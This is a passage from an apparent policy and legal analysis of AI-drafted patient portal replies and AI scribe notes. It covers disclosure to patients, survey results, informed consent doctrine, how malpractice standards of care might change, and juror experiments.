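Clinicians do not usually tell patients about the other aids they use. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Stanford Health Policy's summary of a *JAMA* article by Mello and two colleagues, gives the examples of automatic electrocardiogram readers and summaries from the reference service UpToDate. A specialist in medical data made the same point in a focus group for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, asking whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture. One man interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* agreed, saying of his physician, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told, so that he would know AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

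The comparison with other aids works well for the refill, since the clinic could have sent the same sentence from a template without telling the patient it had used one. It works less well for the nodule, because the AI draft is new text about one man's scan and nobody checks it before the doctor does. A committee has usually checked a template about lung nodules before any patient receives it, and a nurse who drafts a reply for a doctor has clinical training and a license. MedPro Group's *Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent*, guidance from a malpractice insurer, relays the arguments that using AI may be like consulting a colleague or a book and that it may also introduce new kinds of error.

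Opponents of disclosure also argue that the clinician has adopted the draft, so its origin no longer matters. A doctor can adopt the refill reply by checking the drug and the dose. To adopt the advice about the nodule, she has to read the scan report, consider the patient's history and decide whether six months is right for him. Even then, the draft may have anchored her judgment. The argument therefore depends on how well the doctor reviewed the draft, which the patient cannot see.

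A label could also make patients distrust good advice. The refill patient would probably collect her tablets anyway, but the man with the nodule might worry for six months, demand an unnecessary scan, or ignore the reply and miss a scan he needs. Trusting a wrong reply could also be dangerous for him.

According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and her colleagues caution that disclosing every AI tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. They want hospitals to ask how likely a tool is to cause physical harm and whether the patient could use the information, for example to opt out or act differently. The first test gives a much stronger reason to disclose AI drafting in the nodule reply than in the refill. The result of the second test is less clear, because the man can ask to speak to his doctor but cannot check the advice himself.

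Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, proposes a similar rule that she calls proportionate transparency. Under this rule, the more AI influences a treatment decision, the greater the physician's duty to explain it, according to Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). This seems the fairest principle, but it is awkward to apply to an inbox because a hospital that labels only serious messages must first identify them. Labeling every signed reply is easier, though some labels on refill messages will be pointless.

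### How patients respond to disclosure

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers surveyed members of the patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023, and 1,455 of 2,511 responded. Participants read up to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Each came with a reply written by either physicians or GPT-3.5. Two physicians had checked the AI's replies and made minimal changes, so these were close to signed replies.

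The researchers also varied whether participants saw a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label. Some labels were false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

Participants rated the AI's text 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37) and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. Labeling a reply as AI had a smaller, negative effect, lowering satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Satisfaction was 78% for replies labeled as AI, 82% for those labeled as human and 81% for those with no label.

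Cavalier and colleagues did not find that the label's effect depended on who wrote the reply. If it does not, the effects of label and authorship can be added together. An honestly labelled AI reply would then score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled human reply, so a hospital that adopted AI drafting and disclosed it might still have more satisfied patients than before. In Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025), senior author Anand Chowdhury said that disclosure "won't alienate patients".

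Participants also did not mind the AI label more on a message about possible cancer than on one about a refill. The researchers had expected a difference and suggest that patients had not yet formed detailed views about where AI belongs, or that the sample was too small. More recent research suggests that patients do distinguish between these cases. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* reports on interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical center, published in 2026. Nearly all insisted that a clinician review each draft before it was sent, and most wanted to know when AI had drafted a message. They accepted a clerical tone in a refill reply, but many expected more care and reassurance about a worrying test result, and some wanted the clinician to write that reply themselves or talk to them.

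A 2026 survey of 1,185 patients found a similar split, according to TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* For logistical matters such as scheduling and refills, 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply. For medical questions, 63.1% were willing to wait for a health care professional. In mental health care, 63.9% wanted to hear directly from a therapist, although 50.2% were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed.

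### What stated preferences cannot show

The survey asked patients to choose between a quick answer from AI and a slower one from a clinician. With a signed reply, the patient still waits for a clinician, but the clinician starts from an AI draft, an option the survey did not offer. The 63.1% who would wait might be content with a signed reply, or might feel it was not what they had waited for. The live pilots gave little evidence that drafts bring answers sooner.

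People imagining a nodule may misjudge how they would react, because they do not feel the fear of a patient who has one. They may also ask for information they would never use. In surveys that Mello and her colleagues cite, 63% of US adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. This is consistent with the lower satisfaction in the Duke study, since people often want to know things they do not like hearing. But neither result shows whether patients who read the label would then read the advice more carefully.

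Patient satisfaction is an especially poor guide to safety. The AI's replies at Duke tended to be longer and more detailed, and probably seemed more empathetic. A long, kind message telling a woman with a swollen calf to rest for a week could score well until she learned that a blood clot was causing the swelling.

The results on wording have a similar weakness. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five disclosure statements, and 893 responded. The shortest statement ranked first most often, with 33%: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It does not mention AI, and if Dr. T. sent the draft unchanged, it is misleading about who wrote the message. Participants may have preferred it because it disclosed the least. The AI label in the experiment indicated that AI had written the reply, so the experiment did not measure how patients respond when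 told accurately that AI drafted a message and a clinician reviewed it.

### What health systems have decided

UC San Diego Health began using AI-drafted replies in spring 2023 and chose to tell patients about them well before AB 3030 became law. Members of its AI governance committee debated whether disclosure was necessary, since clinicians already used other documentation shortcuts without announcing them and a mention of AI might worry patients. The committee decided that transparency mattered more, and the software now adds a line to replies that began as AI drafts: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

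Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, write that hundreds of other institutions had since adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on disclosure. They want professional organizations, such as the American Medical Association or the National Academy of Medicine, to write national guidelines.

Their wording is more informative than the statement the Duke participants preferred, because it mentions both automatic generation and human review. But "generated automatically" could also describe a form letter, and "edited" is untrue if the physician changed nothing. A line that the software adds every time is also no evidence of review. A more accurate version would vary with what the clinician did, for example by leaving out "edited" when the clinician sent the draft unchanged.

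Other systems have chosen differently. Duke planned to adopt the wording that its participants ranked highest. In the Colorado system that Detner used, doctors could delete the disclosure before sending a message, whether they had completely rewritten the draft or barely read it. Officials at several health systems told The New York Times that they did not disclose AI-generated content in these messages (*That message from your doctor?*, 2024).

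Becker's Hospital Review's *Critics bristle over creating MyChart messages with AI* reports two of their reasons. Brian Patterson of UW Health in Wisconsin cited the concern that people would see a disclaimer as an excuse to send drafts without vetting them properly. Paul Testa of NYU Langone said that a label could devalue the clinical advice, even when the patient's own physician had endorsed it. The Duke results suggest that labels do have the effect Testa described, but that it is small. Patterson's concern is partly about clinicians, and a survey of patients cannot test whether labels make clinicians careless.

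Hospitals could instead put one general notice in the portal's terms of use. That would avoid repeated labels, but few patients would see it. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticizes the "front-door consent" that clinics already collect through long forms, which patients rarely read but must accept to get care. Such a notice would protect the hospital from complaints more than it would help the man with the nodule.

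### Whether informed consent law already requires disclosure

Doctors must give patients certain information before treatment so that the patients can decide whether to accept it. A patient who sues over a lack of informed consent complains that her doctor left something out, which is a different claim from one over bad advice. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out what she has to prove in the United States:

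- The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the law required them to disclose.
- That risk materialized.
- She, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently if she had known.
- No exception applies, such as an emergency.

About half of states require a doctor to disclose what a reasonable physician would customarily disclose. A patient in one of those states would struggle to show that physicians customarily disclose AI drafting, since most health systems using the tool in 2024 did not.

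Courts in the other states consider what is material to the patient. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a doctor had not told a young man that his back surgery carried a risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely attach significance to it in deciding whether to have the treatment.

The AI's role is material only if a reasonable patient who knew of it might have chosen differently. A patient's lawyer can cite surveys in which most people want to be told about AI, but people may want to know a fact that wouldn't change their decision. The refill patient would have taken her tablets anyway. The man with the nodule has to decide whether to wait six months for a scan, and he might ask for a second opinion if he knew AI had drafted the reply.

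An informed-consent claim over an undisclosed AI draft would face obstacles. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude a portal message. Most courts also limit material information to the diagnosis, the treatment and its alternatives, and their risks and benefits. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a surgeon should have disclosed his limited experience with a type of brain operation. But a substantial majority of courts have rejected such claims, reasoning that only information about the procedure itself is material. If a surgeon's inexperience is usually not material, the use of software to draft a message probably isn't either.

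Informed consent doctrine also fits a drafting tool poorly because the patient consents to a drug or a scan, not to the message that helps her decide. The risk the hospital did not mention is that the draft might be wrong. If an error in it harmed her, she may already have an ordinary malpractice claim, whether or not AI wrote the draft.

Cohen thinks courts might be more willing to find a duty to disclose in some situations, though he considers even these uncertain. They include AI that is hard to understand, plays an unusually large part in the decision, or is used to cut costs rather than improve the patient's health. A lawyer could try to argue that drafted replies meet all three descriptions. A manager at Epic told the Times that the tool was not designed to improve clinical outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital would answer that giving clinicians more time also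 benefits patients.

Cohen's other situation is one in which the patient asks whether AI was used. Courts in a few states have held that a provider who misrepresents their credentials in answer to a patient's question may be liable for breach of informed consent. One court refused to apply this theory to a patient whose doctor had misled her, but suggested that she might sue for fraud. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks directly therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who never raises the subject. Gerke thinks current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, but she also makes an exception for direct questions.

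Courts have barely considered any of this. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) called the question untested in the legal system, and Gerke said in October 2025 that case law was still limited.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centered test of what information is material in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A UK patient would therefore not have to show that doctors customarily disclose their use of AI, but she would have to show that the use of AI mattered to her decision about treatment. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that the law may well allow clinicians to use AI in patient care without explicit consent.

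A 2025 Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, and this would presumably cover a signed reply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a person interacts directly with an AI system. This requirement fits an automated reply much better than one that reaches the patient through a clinician.

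### Testing whether disclosure helps patients catch errors

Clinicians miss errors in drafts, so patients who check their replies could prevent some harm. The Duke study cannot show whether a label would lead patients to check, because physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy and participants had no planted errors to find.

Researchers could test this with volunteers playing patients. Each would receive a short medical history, such as a clot five years ago, and a signed reply that was either sound or contained an error. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to see no label, a label like UC San Diego's, or that label plus a request to write back if the reply had missed something. They would record who questioned the reply. The request needs its own group because patients might respond to it and not to the mention of AI. If so, a hospital could add the request to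 every message, whether or not AI drafted it.

The effect of labeling replies as AI-drafted would matter as much for sound replies as for faulty ones. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and a label raises the share of patients who question a harmful reply from 10% to 20% and the share who question a sound one from 5% to 8%. Among 10,000 replies, patients would question 10 more harmful ones and 297 more sound ones, so clinicians would answer about 30 unnecessary queries for each additional error patients caught. That might be worthwhile for messages about symptoms, but if clinicians had to answer the queries in the time they now spend reviewing drafts, they could miss more errors themselves.

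A hospital could also randomly include or omit the label on real signed replies. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take about 200 harmful replies in each group. If 1% of replies are harmful, each group would need 20,000 replies, and experts would have to find the harmful ones. A live trial is therefore better suited to measuring how patients treat sound advice. The hospital could check whether patients who saw the label were less likely to collect a prescription or attend a repeat scan.

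Assigning labels to whole clinics instead of single messages would test Patterson's concern about carelessness. If clinicians took the label as an excuse, they would spend less time on drafts and miss more errors in draft replies to test messages from invented patients. If the label's statement that they had reviewed the message made them more careful, they would miss fewer errors, and the label could protect even patients who never read it.

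## How the standard of care could change for AI-assisted messages and notes

Negligence law will still require competent care, but what a competent clinician does with an AI draft may change. A nurse who signs drafts about new symptoms without opening the chart might be following ordinary practice in 2026 but be negligent for doing the same thing in 2030. The standard could change because clinicians change their habits, professional bodies publish guidance, expert witnesses describe competent care differently, a legislature passes a statute, or a court decides that the usual practice is careless.

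### Custom, and the courts that have overruled it

David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, said on Medical Economics' podcast that AI can become part of the standard of care once enough physicians in the same subspecialty use it or, for a hospital's own conduct, once enough hospitals nationally do. He expects this to happen gradually and unevenly. No fixed percentage turns a practice into a custom. About one physician in five was using AI to draft replies at the start of 2026, so a doctor who ignores the drafts is clearly still within ordinary practice.

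Custom is also hard to prove. Malpractice scholar Philip Peters explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024) that expert witnesses often cannot know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Many courts that officially follow custom therefore let experts testify about whether care was "acceptable" without asking how common it was.

Malpractice experts could have better evidence of custom for drafted replies than they usually do, because record systems log what reviewers do. Suppose the logs from 200 clinics showed that clinicians opened the chart before signing only 15% of drafts about new symptoms. A defense expert could present that figure as custom, but it would show only what busy clinicians do. Peters quotes the physician David Eddy's warning that measuring practice and making it the standard risks "installing an inappropriate practice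 as the standard of care".

Courts have occasionally held that a whole industry was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The crews would have received a storm warning if they had had working radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied them. The federal appeals court still held the owners of the two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

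*A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) describes the best-known medical example, *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A 32-year-old woman lost sight to glaucoma that her eye doctors had not tested for. Ophthalmologists did not routinely screen patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court found the doctors negligent even though they had followed this custom.

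A patient's lawyer could argue that opening a chart, like the glaucoma test in *Helling*, is a quick precaution against a rare catastrophe. The argument would face resistance because other courts have mostly declined to follow *Helling*. New Jersey's Supreme Court has come closest, in a footnote saying that custom is not conclusive when a risk is obvious and a precaution is available. That reasoning would fit the calf-pain example, where the patient's own message revealed the danger, better than a case where the danger was hard to find in the chart.

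### The 2024 restatement of malpractice law

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, law professors and practicing lawyers, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Restatements summarize the common law and sometimes recommend improvements. They do not bind courts, but courts often cite them.

Section 5 defines the standard of care as what comparable providers would consider competent in a similar situation, which may differ from what they usually do. If most family doctors signed drafts about leg pain without opening the chart, but would admit that this was not competent care, section 5 would not protect a doctor who did the same.

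The ALI's wording was a compromise. According to Peters, custom presumptively set the standard of care in an early draft. Lawyers who represent patients objected, and the drafters removed that language. The later comments still describe prevailing practices as usually competent and often a useful benchmark. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 article in *JAMA*, describes the result as a shift away from strict reliance on custom that lets juries override custom in some cases.

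Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer who co-wrote that article, expects modest effects. In Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), he says that a practice all doctors follow would still be very hard to challenge, because they presumably consider it competent. A patient has a better chance if a group of doctors thinks the practice unreasonable. A patient injured by a drafted reply would therefore benefit from finding respected clinicians who had publicly objected to signing without checking the chart, even if few of their colleagues had stopped doing it.

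It is unclear how much the restatement would change state law. Peters counted 21 jurisdictions in 2000 that had rejected custom as decisive or endorsed a reasonable-physician test, and he cites later research finding that most states now use similar wording in their model jury instructions. In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) claim that all US jurisdictions do. That is hard to reconcile with New Jersey's model instruction, which refers to the knowledge and skill that the "average physician" normally has. Much of the disagreement is probably about how to classify ambiguous wording.

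It is also uncertain whether state courts will adopt section 5 of the new restatement. As of March 2025, no reported court opinion had examined the restatement, according to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog. The US Supreme Court cited it a year later in *Chiles v. Salazar* (Hunter, 2026, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*), but that case concerned free speech, so the citation is little evidence of what state courts will do.

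Two of the circumstances that courts are to consider under section 5 matter for signed replies. One is the resources available to the provider in that setting. A nurse with forty seconds per message could cite the lack of time, but the hospital that set the pace would have difficulty doing so. The other is any representation by the provider about the level of care. A closing line stating that a named doctor "reviewed and edited" the reply is arguably such a representation. A hospital that adds the line automatically may be promising a review that its clinicians do not carry out.

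### Practice guidelines and professional guidance

No widely accepted clinical guideline yet explains how to review an AI-drafted reply. If a specialty society wrote one, it would help doctors more than patients under section 6 of the restatement. Evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough to support a finding that the doctor met the standard of care, but evidence of a departure is not enough to prove negligence, and the patient still needs an expert.

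Mark Hall, one of the restatement's drafters, defends this difference in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026). His example is a woman at ordinary risk of breast cancer, for whom one authoritative body recommends a mammogram every two years and another recommends one every year. A doctor who follows the first recommendation has acted on a respectable opinion. Departing from the second proves little by itself, because the doctor may have been following the first.

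Stewart and Peck, who represent patients, object that the rule gives clinicians a defense but gives patients no matching way to support a claim. They also argue that professional bodies have interests of their own. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a federal appeals court refused to rely on guidelines from pathologists' organizations because the organizations had moved from scientific inquiry into litigation policy. A medical association that said a quick reading of each draft was enough would invite the same criticism, particularly if it cited no evidence that a quick reading catches errors.

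Hall also cites *Arpin v. United States*, which involved a form of review similar to sign-off. The trial judge found that a physician supervising a resident must personally examine every patient the resident examines. The appeals court rejected this requirement because Medicare's payment rules excused supervisors from doing so routinely and the patient's expert had not effectively rebutted those rules, but it upheld the finding of negligence on another ground. By analogy, a federal payment rule that specified when a clinician must open the chart before signing a draft could influence malpractice cases, even though its purpose was billing.

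Existing professional guidance on AI is more general. In its 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US physicians, holds physicians responsible for decisions made with AI. It says physicians should be able to justify following an AI recommendation, and that those who apply no human judgment to the output generally violate their professional duties. The UK's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make using AI. The American Medical Association gives more attention to other parties and wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm.

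A doctor who signed a draft after six seconds would have trouble satisfying the Federation's guidance, which an expert witness could cite. But none of these bodies has specified how long a review should take or when the reviewer should open the chart, so their guidance would not settle a case in which the doctor had read the draft but missed something.

### A duty to review drafts in a defined way

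Clinicians already have to take reasonable care over what they sign. Courts could come to expect particular steps as part of that care, such as opening the chart before answering any message about a new symptom.

Learned Hand later expressed the underlying comparison as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose opening the chart takes a minute of a clinician's time, worth $2, and a missed emergency costs the patient $500,000 on average. The check is then worth making if it prevents more than one such injury in every 250,000 messages. A message about a swollen calf very probably meets that test, and a message asking where to park does not.

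Berz notes that English courts weigh the same considerations as the formula but do not use it as a legal test, and that it works only when someone knows the numbers. For drafted replies, nobody knows P, because no study has measured how many injuries opening the chart would prevent. A trial comparing reviewers who had to open the chart with reviewers who could choose whether to open it would provide that figure. An expert could also argue from a few serious injuries in which the chart contained a warning, but the other side would reply that hindsight makes the warning look more obvious than it was.

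States would differ on how common opening the chart must be before the standard of care requires it. Where custom sets the standard, an expert would have to say that clinicians in the field ordinarily open the chart for such messages. Where section 5 governs, fewer clinicians would have to do so, as long as their peers considered it incompetent to skip that step.

This change seems the most likely of the three to come first. The precaution requires little effort and no new technology, and many clinicians would probably say they already take it. The change will probably come for one kind of message at a time, and for messages about chest pain or swollen legs well before those about rashes.

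A statute could speed it up, but California's legislators weakened the requirement for independent judgment in AB 1979 before they passed it.

### A duty to use AI tools

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau predicted that malpractice law would require the use of AI in certain sectors of diagnosis once a machine was "demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians" (quoted in Berz). The reasoning resembles that of *The T.J. Hooper*. A competent professional uses a better device if it is available at a reasonable cost, and one who refuses has to explain the resulting injury.

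Froomkin and his co-authors feared that a duty to use AI for diagnosis would grow into pressure to leave diagnosis to it entirely. Doctors would then lose the ability to check the results, and new training data would consist mostly of the AI's own diagnoses. They proposed changing liability law to keep physicians meaningfully involved. *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers in Physicians Practice, expresses a similar worry about lost skills but also predicts that AI will raise the standard clinicians must meet.

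Berz disagrees that better average performance creates a duty. She thinks a doctor should have to use a diagnostic tool only if three conditions hold:

- A regulator has approved it.
- A body with authority over clinical practice, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, has endorsed it.
- The doctor has enough information about its purpose, training data and limitations to judge whether it suits the patient.

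If all three hold, she would expect a doctor to use the tool or give a good reason not to. Evidence that the tool worked badly for patients like this one would be enough, but unease about AI would not. She adds that a doctor would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor could understand in clinical terms why the system made it.

Her main argument is that average performance is a poor guide to individual cases. A tool can outperform doctors overall and still do worse for patients who were rare in its training data, and a duty based on the average would harm those patients to benefit the majority. A tool may also perform worse in hospitals than it did in development. She cites research in which models used in hospital settings missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Adopting AI also takes work that accuracy figures don't measure. The National Health Service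 lists 29 compliance steps for deploying it, 20 of which are legally required.

Berz's case is weaker where she argues that a patient should have to show that the system was better than the particular doctor, since a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat an expert. This requirement makes sense for causation, because an expert who did as well without the tool caused no harm by not using it. But it fits poorly with the objective standard for breach. A doctor cannot defend a mistake by claiming to be worse than average, and it would be strange if an excellent tool mattered less because its user was unusually weak or strong.

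The two positions are closer than they look, because Froomkin and his co-authors make the duty depend on *demonstrated* superiority, and a court would want some authority to confirm that superiority. In England, the bodies Berz names would naturally do this. In the United States, a jury could hear two experts disagree about the same clinical trial, so a duty might arise earlier and with less warning. However, tort law does not usually move far ahead of the profession. Hall observes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that it adapts to existing medical practice and is poorly suited to leading reform.

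Both arguments concern diagnosis, and Berz explicitly excludes generative AI. A diagnosis usually has a right answer that a later scan or biopsy can confirm, so researchers can test whether a system is more accurate than doctors. When replying to a patient, a clinician also has to ask the right questions, convey the right urgency and suit the reply to the reader. In the study at Brigham and Women's Hospital, when oncologists answered the same messages without help, the content of their replies agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Without an agreed best reply, it is hard to show that a model's replies are better.

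Berz also distinguishes tools that improve accuracy from tools that mainly save time, and considers it riskier to rely on the second kind. Drafting tools are mostly the second kind. Health systems bought them to reduce workload, but the pilots found that they saved little time, and none established that patients received safer advice. A court has no good reason to require clinicians to use them. Before that changed, researchers would have to show in live care that clinicians send fewer harmful replies with drafts than without them, and most comparable clinics would probably have to be using the tools already.

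Error-checking tools are a better candidate, because their purpose is safety. A program that flags a possible blood clot in a patient's message comes close to diagnosing, and researchers could measure how many clots it catches. Berz's conditions also apply reasonably well. A professional body could endorse the checker for particular symptoms, the vendor could disclose which parts of the chart it reads, and each warning could point to the words that prompted it.

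At the current accuracy of checking systems, many patients harmed by unchecked drafts would be unable to prove causation. RAEC, the Stanford checking system, found 58% of the errors that a physician identified. If clinicians acted on 80% of its correct warnings, the chance that it would have prevented a patient's harm would be about 46% (0.58 × 0.80), which is below the legal standard of "more likely than not". The patient could strengthen her case by having an expert run the checker on the actual draft. If it flagged the error, causation would depend only on whether the clinician would have acted on the warning.

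### Accepting automated replies for some messages

The third possible change would relax the standard of care so that a hospital could meet it while letting software answer certain messages without review. A patient harmed by one of those messages would have to show more than that nobody had reviewed it.

Reminders and directions to the clinic already go out largely without clinician sign-off. The disputed cases are questions that carry some clinical risk, such as whether a patient can take a missed tablet late. To automate those replies, a hospital would need evidence that they did harm no more often than replies from its staff. If independent clinicians checked 3,000 automated replies and found no harmful ones, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies was below one in 1,000. It would also need the rate for staff replies, which hospitals do not normally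 collect, and would have to repeat the check whenever the vendor changed the model.

Early adopters take the greater legal risk under a custom rule, but Peters argues that section 5 is more favorable to defensible innovation. Aaron similarly says that a practice followed by only 20% of doctors may be legitimate if it is reasonable. In a state that adopted section 5, use by a minority of respected hospitals with good published results might therefore be enough to support a practice. In England, *Bolam* does not require majority support either.

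If software answered clinical questions on a hospital's behalf with no doctor involved, responsibility would move to the hospital. Hall's chapter describes a duty of reasonable care on medical institutions to the extent that they "make or actively review" medical decisions, which seems to cover this case. Hall wonders whether AI's involvement in clinical decisions as they happen will push the law to a tipping point at which institutions bear much broader liability. The portal's terms of use would probably not free the hospital from liability, since the American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on malpractice has a section entitled "No Waiver of Liability".

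Statutes could stop the standard of care from changing, regardless of the evidence. Once AB 1979 takes effect, California hospitals could not let AI perform clinical functions independently, even if trials had good results. Utah's prescription pilot suggests that other states may decide differently.

### Notes drafted by ambient scribes

Ambient scribes raise the same questions about review, and the notes they draft stay in the chart for years. As Unutzer describes in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, the software records and transcribes the consultation, picks out what seems clinically relevant and arranges it under standard headings. The physician then reviews and signs the draft. Federal Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to sign entries in the record, regardless of who or what wrote them.

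Software that drafts visit notes can invent a finding, leave out something the patient said, or get a dose wrong. Unutzer cites a 2025 study that found clinically significant errors in the drafts. The clinician who signs the note was in the room, and so is better placed to catch these errors than a nurse reviewing a portal reply. That advantage shrinks with time, because a doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day may remember the last patient's account clearly but barely remember the first's. Reading a fluent note can also replace the doctor's own memory of the visit, which the doctor needs to check the note.

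Courts have long treated competent record-keeping as part of a physician's duty, and have found causation where a faulty record led to an unnecessary operation or one on the wrong part of the body. A claim over an AI-drafted note succeeds only if the software makes a significant error, the physician misses it, the note falls below the standard of care, and the error injures the patient. Unutzer considers this unlikely for any one visit but not across a large health system. If 1% of drafts contained a significant error, physicians missed 30% of them, and 1% of the missed errors caused injury, a system with a million visits a year would injure 30 patients annually.

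The person who relies on a note is often not the clinician who signed it. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has had no blood clots "since the one after my knee operation", and the AI scribe records "no history of blood clots". The doctor signs the note. Two years later she writes to the clinic about an aching calf, and the model drafting the reply has the note in its prompt and recommends rest. The nurse reviewing the draft checks the chart, as a careful reviewer should, and finds the same false statement there.

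The nurse's check fails because the draft and the chart contain the same error. She may not have been negligent, since she was entitled to rely on a colleague's signed note unless something in the message contradicted it. The patient has a better claim against the doctor who signed the note, but it may be too late to sue because the mistake is two years old. As clinics use AI to draft both messages and notes, comparing a message with the chart will become a less independent check, and the safety of replies will depend more on the accuracy of notes.

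The recording could prove what the patient said, if the clinic still had it. Berz discusses English cases on missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court judged the injured worker's evidence more favorably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a defendant could not produce a call log but had no duty to keep it, and the judge drew no inference against the defendant. A clinic that deletes recordings or the original text of drafted replies after the doctor signs would therefore want to know whether any rule requires it to keep them.

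The first lawsuits over AI scribes concern privacy. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it used an ambient scribe to record visits without proper consent. He also alleges that his note included a false statement that he had agreed to the recording. If that is true, a clinician signed a note describing a conversation that never took place, an error that someone who was in the room should have caught.

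AI scribes may affect the standard of care differently from AI-drafted replies. Doctors like scribes and are adopting them quickly, so their use could become customary without becoming a duty, since a doctor who types good notes by hand harms nobody. The more plausible new requirement is that doctors review and correct each note before seeing the next patient. Deepika Srivastava of the insurer The Doctors Company already advises physicians to review scribe notes carefully for accuracy and completeness, and an expert witness could use this kind of advice to show what careful practices do.

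### How jurors might judge a clinician who used AI

Even when the standard of care is clear, a jury decides whether the defendant met it. In a 2021 experiment published in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might treat AI advice. About 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a case. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version.

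When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation for nonstandard care gave the physician no similar protection. Law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics' podcast that laypeople may already see the use of AI as closer to the standard of care than lawyers assume.

For drafted replies, the clearest warning is against deleting good advice. If the draft told the woman with the swollen calf to come in that day and the doctor changed this to a week's rest, the doctor would have replaced standard advice with worse advice. The experiment is less reassuring for a doctor who signs a bad draft, because it tested a nonstandard treatment that a physician might defend as suited to the patient, whereas telling someone with signs of a clot to rest is simply a mistake.

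In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, participants judged cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. Telling them how often the system gave false alarms reduced the effect. A clinic that installs an error checker should expect jurors to react the same way when a clinician ignores a warning. Its lawyers would want the jury to know that more than half of the warnings from a system like RAEC were false by the physician's standard.

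Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate before deciding. They also tend to favor doctors. Peters reports that physicians win about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think the patient should have won, and 70% to 80% of those that reviewers consider a toss-up. Simon notes that people are still skeptical of diagnoses from machines, which could help a doctor who overruled the software and hurt one who signed whatever it wrote.
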